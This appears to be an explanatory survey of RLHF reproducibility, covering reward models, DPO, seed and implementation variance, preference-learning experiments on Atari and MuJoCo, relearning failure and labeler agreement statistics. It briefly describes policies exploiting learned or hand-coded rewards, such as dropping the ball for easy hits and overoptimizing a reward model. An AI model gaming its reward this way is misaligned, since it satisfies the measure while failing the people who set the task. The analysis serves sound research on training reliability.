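# Whether RLHF results replicate across labelers, preference datasets and training runs

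## What RLHF is and what it means for a result to replicate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the policy takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes so as to collect more of it. A designer writes the rule that computes the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as reinforcement learning in which human feedback, rather than that rule, sets the objective. The survey argues for this approach because good reward rules are hard to write. There is no obvious formula for how a household robot should behave, and an agent may find loopholes in a poor rule.

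RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and language model developers now use it as one stage of "post-training", the work that follows a model's initial training on web text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two other stages: instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

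A hand-written reward is code, so anyone who repeats an experiment can copy it and get the same reward for the same behaviour. Even so, reinforcement learning had a poor record of reproducibility. In RLHF, someone has to recruit labelers (people who compare or rate model outputs), write their instructions, choose the texts they see and train a second model on their answers to supply the reward. Lambert warns that published results in the field are "often noisy and hard to reproduce across multiple settings". Does learning the reward from people make reinforcement learning reproducible, or does it move the problem into the labels, the reward model and the choice of labelers?

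### The pipeline on one example

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man writes that he has his first date the next day. He and the woman will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants to know what to bring and do there. The post is the prompt, and the model must summarize it in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

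Training starts from a language model that has only learned to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers train it to imitate good examples. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Their supervised model's summary of the beach post mentioned a date with a girl the man had met a few days earlier, the beach, and his two questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. For its supervised fine-tuning, the researchers paid labelers to write demonstrations and trained on about 13,000 prompts.

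Labelers then compare responses. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred. Suppose a labeler sees the summary just described next to another, which omits how the couple met but mentions that this is his first ever date, that they will cycle and that he is nervous. Both are accurate. The choice depends on what the labeler thinks a summary is for, which the instructions are meant to settle. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to judge how faithfully a summary conveys the post to a reader who cannot see it. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs share responses and a labeler, so 36 of them carry much less information than 36 separate judgments.

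The reward model learns from these pairs to give each response a score, r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

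Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss, −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where y₁ is the response the labeler preferred. If the cycling summary leads by 1, the loss on that pair is 0.31 if the labeler preferred it and 1.31 if she preferred the other summary.

The formula gives each response one score and doesn't account for who the labeler is. A pool in which 73 percent of people firmly prefer the cycling summary and 27 percent firmly reject it therefore leads to the same scores as a pool of people who would each choose it 73 percent of the time. The formula also uses only the differences between scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding to the scores any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted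 preferences nor the best policy in the next stage. Raw scores from two reward models are therefore not comparable, so a repeat study has to compare the rankings or the gaps between scores.

In the last stage the policy, which begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model, writes responses to new prompts and receives the reward model's scores. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this stage, which needs no new labels. Both teams trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The objective has two terms:

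maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those responses. It measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is used because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Raising the learned reward past the point where true quality improves is called overoptimization. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output.

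Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution to this objective, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). If the starting model is equally likely to write either of the two beach summaries, and the cycling summary's reward is higher by 1, the best policy at β = 0.5 writes the cycling summary about 7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1, it writes it about 22,000 times as often. The exponential magnifies errors in the reward in the same way. At β = 0.1, if two reward models differ by only 0.2 on the gap between these summaries, the odds under their best policies differ by a factor of about 7. Actual training runs stop short of the exact solution, but the formula shows how a small disagreement between reward models could become a large one between policies.

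Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same solution to drop the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for the reward and get r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, since only differences count. What remains is a loss that applies to the policy directly, averaged over the preference pairs:

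Loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)))

Minimizing the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training, which removes the random variation from sampling. The results still depend on the labels and all the choices behind them.

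### Reproduction and replication

Researchers have used the words "reproduction" and "replication" in contradictory ways. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, swapped its definitions of the two in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*). The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines the terms for all sciences. It defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies of the same question, each with its own data.

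*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) makes finer distinctions. It defines a result as robust if it holds under a new analysis of the same data, for instance with rewritten code, and generalizable if it holds when both the data and the analysis change.

RLHF fits these schemes awkwardly because a team can rerun training with the same data and code and still get a different model. The simplest remedy is to distinguish reproduction from replication by whether researchers deliberately change anything. Reproduction then means obtaining the same result from the same data and code, while replication means obtaining the same finding with new labelers, data, runs or code. A successful reproduction rules out a slip in the original calculation, but it does not show whether other labelers would have led to the same conclusion.

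Machine learning has paid much less attention to labels than to code. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) sorted 101 papers on scientific rigour by their main concern. Only 4 percent were mainly about whether a labeling process gives the same labels over time with few errors, while 17 percent were mainly about rerunning the original authors' code and data.

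### What a repeat can replace

*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) breaks a study into elements such as investigators, implementation, hardware, data and analysis. Someone repeating an RLHF study can usefully replace any of six parts, and each replacement tests something different.

- Labelers: new people compare the same responses to the same prompts, and the researchers retrain everything that depends on the labels. This tests whether a result belongs to the task or to one labeler pool, meaning the group from which labelers come, with its recruitment, screening and instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test, and they write that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people". Statistics of agreement between labelers give an early hint of how much a new pool could change.
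- Prompts and responses: the same pool judges other texts. This tests whether a finding depends on the subject matter, or on which models wrote the responses.
- Reward model seed: a seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as initial weights, data order and sampling. Training the reward model again on the same pairs with a new seed tests whether the pairs determine the scores, or whether several reward models fit them equally well and differ on other text.
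- Policy seed: the reward model stays and the policy trains again. This tests how much of a result is luck in the reinforcement learning stage. It takes several runs, and a variance formula to separate the spread between runs from noise in the evaluation.
- Code: another team writes the method anew, or uses a different software library. This tests whether the published description contains everything that matters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, the reward scores have mean 0 and variance 1, whereas Stiennon and colleagues only shifted theirs to a mean of 0. Shifting is harmless. Rescaling changes how strongly a given β restrains the policy, so two teams can report the same β and apply different penalties.
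- Judge: the trained models stay as they are, and other labelers, a language model or another reward model compares their outputs. This tests whether a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's, depends on who is judging.

New labelers can enter at two easily confused points in this list, either to judge finished models or to supply the labels for training. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data and asked them to judge the finished models. This can show whether outsiders like the model, but testing whether their own labels would have produced a similar one requires training again.

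Replacing one part at a time also requires a fixed dataset. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a variant in which labelers keep judging fresh responses from the policy while it trains, and the researchers periodically retrain the reward model on those judgments. In this variant, changing the policy seed also changes the responses, the labels and the reward model, so a difference between two runs has no single cause.

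### Four kinds of result

Whether an RLHF result replicates also depends on the claim being tested. The easiest claim to replicate is that RLHF improves on the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues make this claim when they report that labelers prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3. A repeat study only has to find a difference in the same direction, and if the difference is large, even substantial variation in labelers and runs will not reverse it.

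Claims that method A beats method B also concern direction, but the gap is often small and both methods' results depend on tuning. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO matches or improves on PPO in summarization and single-turn dialogue. A repeat could fail because DPO is worse, because the new team tuned PPO better, or by chance. Suppose method A's true win rate is 2 points higher, and each method's win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the variation follows a bell curve, a comparison of one run of each will put B ahead about one time in three. With a true gap of 20 points, that would almost never happen.

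The size of an effect is harder to replicate than its direction. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, plus or minus 3 points. An interval computed from comparisons between two finished models accounts for chance variation in the prompts and judgments, but not for differences between training runs or labeler pools. A repeat can therefore land well outside the interval even if neither study made an error.

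Finally, a study may report a particular behaviour of the trained model. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its answers on tasks where the prompt contained all the needed facts, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The reward model gives each response a single score that combines accuracy with tone, length and whatever else swayed the labelers. Two policies can therefore reach the same average score with different combinations of these qualities. A repeat may match the original win rate and still produce a model that invents facts more often or refuses more requests.

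## Reproducibility with hand-coded rewards and in the first preference experiments

### Seeds, code and settings

Reinforcement learning got its reputation for poor reproducibility on tasks where the reward was a short formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In one task, HalfCheetah, a robot earns reward for running forward fast and loses some for effort. The team ran trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, ten times, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group.

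The two learning curves, which plot reward against training time, looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Anyone who saw the curves labeled as two different methods would have wrongly concluded that one was better. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some divisions look more different than others, so the experiment shows that this mistake can happen but not how often. Five runs was normal at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed, as well as their own, used five seeds or fewer.

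Results also depended on the code. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings. The original code reached an average return (total reward) of 1,939, the second 834 and the third 205. For PPO, changing the policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 units lowered the return from 2,201 to −1,180. Multiplying every reward by a constant also affected the results, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. The DDPG algorithm failed to learn on HalfCheetah when the multiplier was below 0.01.

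The ranking of algorithms also depended on the task. On HalfCheetah, DDPG averaged 5,037 and TRPO about 1,255, but on Hopper, a less stable robot, TRPO scored 2,965 and DDPG 1,632. In a swimming task, a policy could get a respectable return of about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming.

### How many runs a comparison needs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how misleading results from a few runs can be. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that gives a policy only two to three hours of play per game. Most earlier papers on it reported three or five runs. The team trained five published algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets from those runs to imitate the results different laboratories might have obtained. Papers usually summarized results by the median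 score across games, but estimating that median with reasonable certainty required 50 to 100 runs. When the team compared one algorithm with itself, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20 percent.

Few research groups can afford that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting an interval calculated with a stratified bootstrap. Given N runs on each game, a computer randomly draws N runs per game, allowing repeats, and calculates the overall score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The method can work with so few runs per game because ten runs on 26 games supply 260 scores. With three runs per game, however, the intervals were too narrow.

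"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposed replacing the median score across games with the interquartile mean, because a policy can score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. The interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest quarter of all scores and averages the rest.

This analysis cast doubt on much published progress. On six simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their developers claimed to have improved on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several supposedly better algorithms had only a 50 to 70 percent chance of beating the older one on a randomly chosen game. The reported gain of an algorithm called CURL over an older one, DER, depended on using CURL's maximum over several evaluations, which inflated its score. The evidence favoured DER once Agarwal and colleagues corrected for this.

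Publishing the seed can let others reproduce a run exactly, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm would do well with another seed. In *GzDRL* (2026), which describes software for training simulated robots, five runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced identical policies, while the final returns of five runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 7 percent of their mean. The published seed may also happen to favour one algorithm over another in a comparison. Agarwal and colleagues note that fixing the seed may not control every source of randomness, such as variation in computations on graphics processors.

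Reporting has since improved. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes it as standard practice to run 5 to 20 seeds and report an average and a measure of spread. *CIG* (2026), a paper on how policies explore, used five seeds and calls the interquartile mean with bootstrap intervals the "community accepted way" to report results.

Five seeds may still be too few. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three seeds were not enough to rank the methods. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. *Position* (2024), a position paper on the limits of benchmarking, sets the minimum for trustworthy bootstrap intervals at 100 seeds per algorithm and task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives nearly the same number for establishing a 2-point gain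 in language model training.

Different implementations of the same algorithm can also still produce different results. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three of them beat human-level play in half of their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15 percent. In a pilot study of another algorithm, the differences between implementations included how they fill in missing video frames and when they start to reduce random exploration. The researchers also repeated a published study with a different implementation of DDPG and got the opposite result for two of the three outcomes they tested.

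All this variation arose even though the reward was specified exactly. Outside standard benchmarks, papers do not always include the reward formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that only one of ten self-driving papers thoroughly described its reward function and the related settings. Getting these details for the other nine required writing to the teams behind them.

### Learning the same tasks from preferences

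In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested whether a policy could learn eight MuJoCo tasks and seven Atari games without access to the reward. They blacked out the on-screen score in the Atari games. A labeler watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, declared a tie or answered "can't tell". For Atari, labelers were instructed to play the game for five minutes first, then pick the clip in which "better things happen".

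The reward model scores each moment of play. The sum of its scores over a clip replaces r(x, y) in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the team added an assumption that labelers answer at random 10 percent of the time. Labeling continued while the policy trained, because clips from early in training show only bad play and give little information about how to judge good play. When the team collected all the labels at the start, the policy for Pong, a table tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

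Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels, and rewarded the policy with the average of their rescaled scores. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show labelers. For each pair shown, the computer drew ten candidates and favoured those on which the three models disagreed most. Disagreement was a rough guide to which labels would be useful, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random. Because the models influence which pairs labelers see, a different reward model seed can lead to different pairs, so two runs can diverge even if the labelers are perfectly consistent.

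On Atari, the team trained policies on three sources of reward: the game's score, 5,500 comparisons by human contractors, and synthetic labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score. The team judged every policy by the game's score. In Pong and BeamRider, a shooting game, synthetic labels matched or came close to training on the score with only 3,300 comparisons. In Breakout and Space Invaders they never matched it, although the policies improved substantially. Human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often did about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic labels.

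The curves for the true reward and for synthetic labels average three runs, but the human-label curve for each game shows a single run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". A small gap between the human and synthetic curves could come from the labels or from an unlucky run, and these data cannot show which. Two more human-label runs on all seven games would have cost only about $850, plus the effort of organizing the contractors, based on Christiano and colleagues' estimate of about $36 of labor at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing per Atari run.

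The team offered three possible reasons for the weaker results from human labels. Labelers make mistakes, and different contractors working on the same run may judge by different standards. Contractors also worked at an uneven pace, which can concentrate the labels on a narrow range of game situations. In the game Q*bert, the policy trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

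Human labels could also improve results. In Enduro, a racing game, a policy that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it rarely earns reward. Labelers preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their labels outperformed the one trained on the true score. In a MuJoCo task with a robot called Ant, human labels did much better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told labelers to prefer a robot standing upright. Such gains come from the instructions and the labelers' judgment, so a repeat with different instructions might not reproduce them.

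On the MuJoCo tasks, Christiano and colleagues observed that training with learned rewards tended to be "less stable and higher variance", with a similar average result. The curves for the true reward and for synthetic labels each average five runs, while the human-label curve is again a single run, so disagreement among people cannot explain any extra variation between runs.

### A second study with a different algorithm

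*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), by a team that overlapped with the earlier one, extended the method to nine games. In the main experiments, the policy first imitated recordings of an expert player and then trained on preferences. As before, the human-label condition had only one run per setting.

This study found that labelers made mistakes 5 to 10 percent of the time. To isolate the effect of these mistakes, the team corrupted synthetic labels at various rates. Mistakes at the human rate had little effect in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game where points are rare. Most pairs of clips in that game contain no points and count as ties, so few labels carry information. This probably explains why each wrong label does more harm.

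Other differences between human and synthetic labels came from the labelers' priorities rather than from mistakes. Labelers penalized deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, although the game's score does not, and the resulting policy was passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the policy sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. More careful labelers with the same priorities would produce the same problem, but new instructions might fix it.

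Ibarz and colleagues also compared their scores with those of Christiano and colleagues on the six games both studies used, leaving out the expert recordings. The newer study trained its policies with the DQN algorithm and the older one with A3C.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
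| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Scores on Pong and Seaquest are similar, but the others differ by large factors in both directions. DQN estimates the value of each possible action, while A3C adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The two algorithms have different strengths even with the true reward, so these gaps don't measure how much preference learning varies between repeats. Enduro is the clearest example of this difference between algorithms, since Christiano and colleagues had already reported that A3C had trouble learning that game.

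The newer study also used one reward model instead of three, chose its clips at random and collected a different number of labels. Any of these changes, or chance, could explain the drop in BeamRider from 10,000 to 3,000. To separate the causes, a team would have to train both algorithms with both versions of the reward model, using equal numbers of labels and several seeds per combination. The table does support the weaker claim, which Ibarz and colleagues make, that policies can learn from preferences under two very different algorithms, but the scores in individual games did not replicate.

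### Relearning failure

In both studies the reward model and the policy trained side by side. To test the effect of separating them, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their most successful run of each game and used it to train a new policy from scratch. No game showed a significant improvement, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In three exploration games, Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, the new policies did far worse than the originals. The new policies learned behaviour that earned high scores from the reward model but not in the game. During the original training, labelers could mark such behaviour down as soon as it appeared.

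McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, named this relearning failure and studied its causes. Their "sampler" is the policy that trains alongside the reward model and produces the clips for labeling. Their "relearner" is a new policy that starts from random weights and trains on the frozen reward model. They measure the relearner's return under the true reward, which they know because all their labels are synthetic. A relearner that scores well below its sampler indicates that the reward model had guided one policy to good behaviour without capturing the task.

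In one HalfCheetah experiment, McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons fixed at 2,000 per reward model. For each training length, they trained ten reward models, and five relearners on each reward model. Longer training produced better samplers but worse relearners. A well-trained sampler spends most of its time running fast, so most of the labeled clips show fast running. The researchers suggest that the reward model then learns little about the path from bad movement to good, which is the guidance an untrained policy needs. Longer sampler training did not hurt relearners in a simple grid world where the policy had to reach a corner.

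The other main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a two-cell gap. The policy earned reward for staying in one half, the inside. Samplers rarely visited the outside, so the labels contained almost no information about it, and single reward models sometimes gave outside cells spuriously high scores. Some relearners trained on a single model did much better than their samplers, but almost as many ended with close to zero return. With the average of five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, because the spurious scores differed between models and averaging shrank them. The samplers performed about equally well with one model or five, so testing only the samplers would not have revealed the difference.

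These environments are small and have simple true rewards, and the authors caution that the remedies may not work in larger systems. But a program generated the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so the failures can occur without inconsistent labelers or a wrong model of how people choose.

A fixed hand-coded reward has no exact counterpart to relearning failure. The formula gives a grid cell the same value regardless of which policies have visited it, whereas a reward model is an estimate whose accuracy depends on which states the sampler visited. A new policy can still fail under a hand-coded reward because of its seed, which is not a fault in the reward, or exploit a loophole in the formula that was also there for every earlier policy.

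Designers can fit a hand-coded reward to one algorithm, and another algorithm might do badly with the same formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports that all eight teams who described their design process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until their algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

### What a learned reward removes, keeps and adds

Learning a reward from preferences means designers don't have to choose a formula and tune its weights, which removes the variation between their choices. But some of the reward design moves into the instructions to labelers. For Hopper, Christiano and colleagues told labelers to favour the robot whose centre moved further to the right and to use its height to break ties. These instructions are a reward rule written in prose, so a replication that worded them differently would set a different task.

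A policy still trains by reinforcement learning once it has a reward model, so the sources of variation that Henderson and Agarwal documented all remain, including seeds, code, network size, the choice of task and the scale of the reward. Preferences don't determine that scale, and it affected the stability of training, so Ibarz and colleagues had to choose it by experiment.

The additions are the labels, the selection of clips and the training of the reward model. Even the labelers' working hours can matter: Christiano and colleagues attributed irregular progress on Hopper to one contractor who departed from the usual schedule. If S is a policy's true score and R is the frozen reward model that trained it, the variance of the score across complete repeats splits into two parts:

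Var(S) = E[Var(S | R)] + Var(E[S | R])

The term E[Var(S | R)] is the average variance in score among policies that share a reward model. Var(E[S | R]) is the variance in average score across reward models, and it is zero for a hand-coded reward because every repeat uses the same R. Estimating both terms requires several reward models and several policies for each, as in the HalfCheetah experiment, which used ten reward models with five relearners each. A team that repeats only the policy stage cannot estimate Var(E[S | R]), however many seeds it runs.

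## How far labelers agree with each other and with themselves

Ibarz and colleagues could count their labelers' mistakes because every Atari game keeps a score. Summaries and chatbot answers have no such score, so researchers instead measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different labelers give the same judgment on the same item. High agreement suggests that new labelers from the same pool would produce similar training data. Low agreement is harder to interpret because it may come from carelessness, responses of nearly equal quality, or labelers who want different things, and each cause has different consequences for a team that repeats a study with new labelers.

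### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement, the share of items on which two labelers give the same answer, makes tasks with few possible answers look more reliable than they are. For example, if two labelers compare the same 200 pairs of summaries and each picks the left-hand summary in 100 pairs at random, they will agree on about 100 pairs, or 50%, by chance.

| | Second labeler prefers left | Second labeler prefers right |
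|---|---|---|
| First labeler prefers left | 73 | 27 |
| First labeler prefers right | 27 | 73 |

They agree on 146 pairs, or 73 percent. Two people tossing coins would agree on about 100 pairs, so the labelers have covered only 46 percent of the distance from coin tossing to perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa expresses this correction for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each labeler kept their own mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. In the example p_e is 0.5, so κ = 0.23 / 0.5 = 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

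Kappa depends on how researchers record the answers. Suppose two labelers each choose the longer summary 80 percent of the time and agree on 73 percent of comparisons. If the researchers record each choice as "longer" or "shorter", chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent and kappa is 0.16. If they record the same choices as "left" or "right", with positions shuffled, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.46.

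Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between judgments of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between judgments drawn at random from the whole dataset. For the table above, alpha is also 0.46. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with any number of labelers and with missing judgments. For rating scales, both statistics have weighted versions that count a three-point gap as a larger disagreement than a one-point gap.

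### Published agreement rates

In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent of summary comparisons (standard error 4 points), and their hired labelers agreed with them on 77 percent (standard error 2 points). The difference is smaller than its own standard error of about 4.5 points, so it is no evidence that labelers matched the researchers better than the researchers matched each other. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labelers who supplied the training data for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time, nearly the same rate as among Stiennon's researchers.

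Both teams worked to get these rates. Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. They did so because labelers in the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had favoured summaries that copied from the text, and had low agreement with the researchers. The higher rate shows that people can learn a research team's standard, but not that untrained people share it. A second team could train its labelers equally well to a different standard.

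In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by contrast, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. The crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two responses at each step. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response.

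For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students in computer science relabel 720 of these response pairs to find out what people disagree about in such data. The students had an hour of training but deliberately vague instructions to judge "quality". Two students judged each pair in two formats. In the comparison format, they chose the better response or neither, and said how much better it was. In the rating format, they scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred the preference from the two scores.

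Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared two labeler pools, one of highly educated staff with several rounds of training and one of people hired from the general public. Both pools judged 209 pairs of responses to prompts on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could call a pair a tie.

| Comparison | Possible answers | Same answer | Opposite answers |
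|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 27% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, labelers with researchers | 2 | 77% | 23% |
| Yan and colleagues, staff with public | 3 | 70% | 4.5% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, comparison format | 3 | 59% | 19% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, rating format | 3 | 54% | 14% |

Raw agreement rates from two-way and three-way choices are not comparable. In the comparison format, students chose the first response 43 percent of the time, the second 37 percent and neither 20 percent, so they would agree about 36 percent of the time by chance, compared with 50 percent for a two-way choice. Forced choices can also make indifferent labelers appear to disagree, because they must pick a response even when they see no difference.

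In Yan and colleagues' test, most of the disagreement between the two pools involved ties. Among items with a better or worse verdict, 77 percent of labels matched and 6.5 percent were opposite. The remaining 16.5 percent must be items that one pool called ties. When both pools picked a side, they agreed about 92 percent of the time.

Opposite answers were much more common among the students. The prompts could explain this, since judging a mathematics answer depends less on taste than judging a conversation about a sensitive subject. The vague instructions could also explain it, as could the method of comparison. If each pool's label combined several people's votes, individual errors would partly cancel before the pools were compared. No two rows of the table differ in only one of these respects, so the table cannot show how much each matters.

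Yan and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 85 items, chosen mainly because the two human pools had disagreed about them. GPT-4's labels matched the staff's on 64 percent of these items and the public's on 44 percent. Yan and colleagues present the 64 percent as lower than the public's 70 percent agreement with the staff, but neither GPT-4 figure measures how well it would do on ordinary items.

### Three explanations for 73 percent

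Suppose that every item has a right answer and each labeler independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Setting this to 0.73 gives an error rate of about 0.16. The majority of a panel of three is wrong when at least two members err, which happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 0.07. Two separate panels of three therefore agree on 0.93² + 0.07², or about 87 percent of items, and two panels of five agree on 94 percent.

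Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but on every item the same 84 percent of people want one thing and the other 16 percent want the opposite. Two people drawn at random agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², which is again 73 percent. Random panels of three also match 87 percent of the time on average, but any given pair of panels matches on every item or on none. Larger random panels are more likely to choose what the majority wants. A pool recruited entirely from the minority reverses every label, and recruiting more people from the same source doesn't correct the labels.

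A third possibility is that labelers agree perfectly on 46 percent of items and guess on the other 54 percent, where two labelers match half the time. Agreement is then 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5, or 73 percent again. Adding labelers doesn't help in this case either, because a majority vote among people who are guessing is still random.

| Source of disagreement | Same labeler asked twice | Two random panels of three | Pool from the 16 percent |
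|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors at a rate of 0.16 | 73% | 87% | no such group |
| Fixed split of 84 to 16 | 100% | 87% on average | reverses every label |
| Guesses on 54% of items | 73% | 73% | no such group |

Real labels presumably mix all three. A published rate of 73 percent cannot show the proportions, and neither can a reward model trained on the labels, because the Bradley-Terry formula does not include who gave each label. But the table suggests testing this by showing labelers the same items again.

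### Asking the same labeler twice

Let p be a labeler's probability of choosing the left-hand response on a certain item. If her second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, she repeats herself with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging over labelers gives a simple relation:

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 · Var(p)

Var(p) is the variance of p across labelers on the same item. If all labelers have the same p, the gap is zero, even if each labeler is inconsistent. If 84% of labelers always choose one response and 16% always choose the other, the gap is 27 points. A study therefore needs to measure labelers' agreement with each other and with themselves on the same items to determine how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

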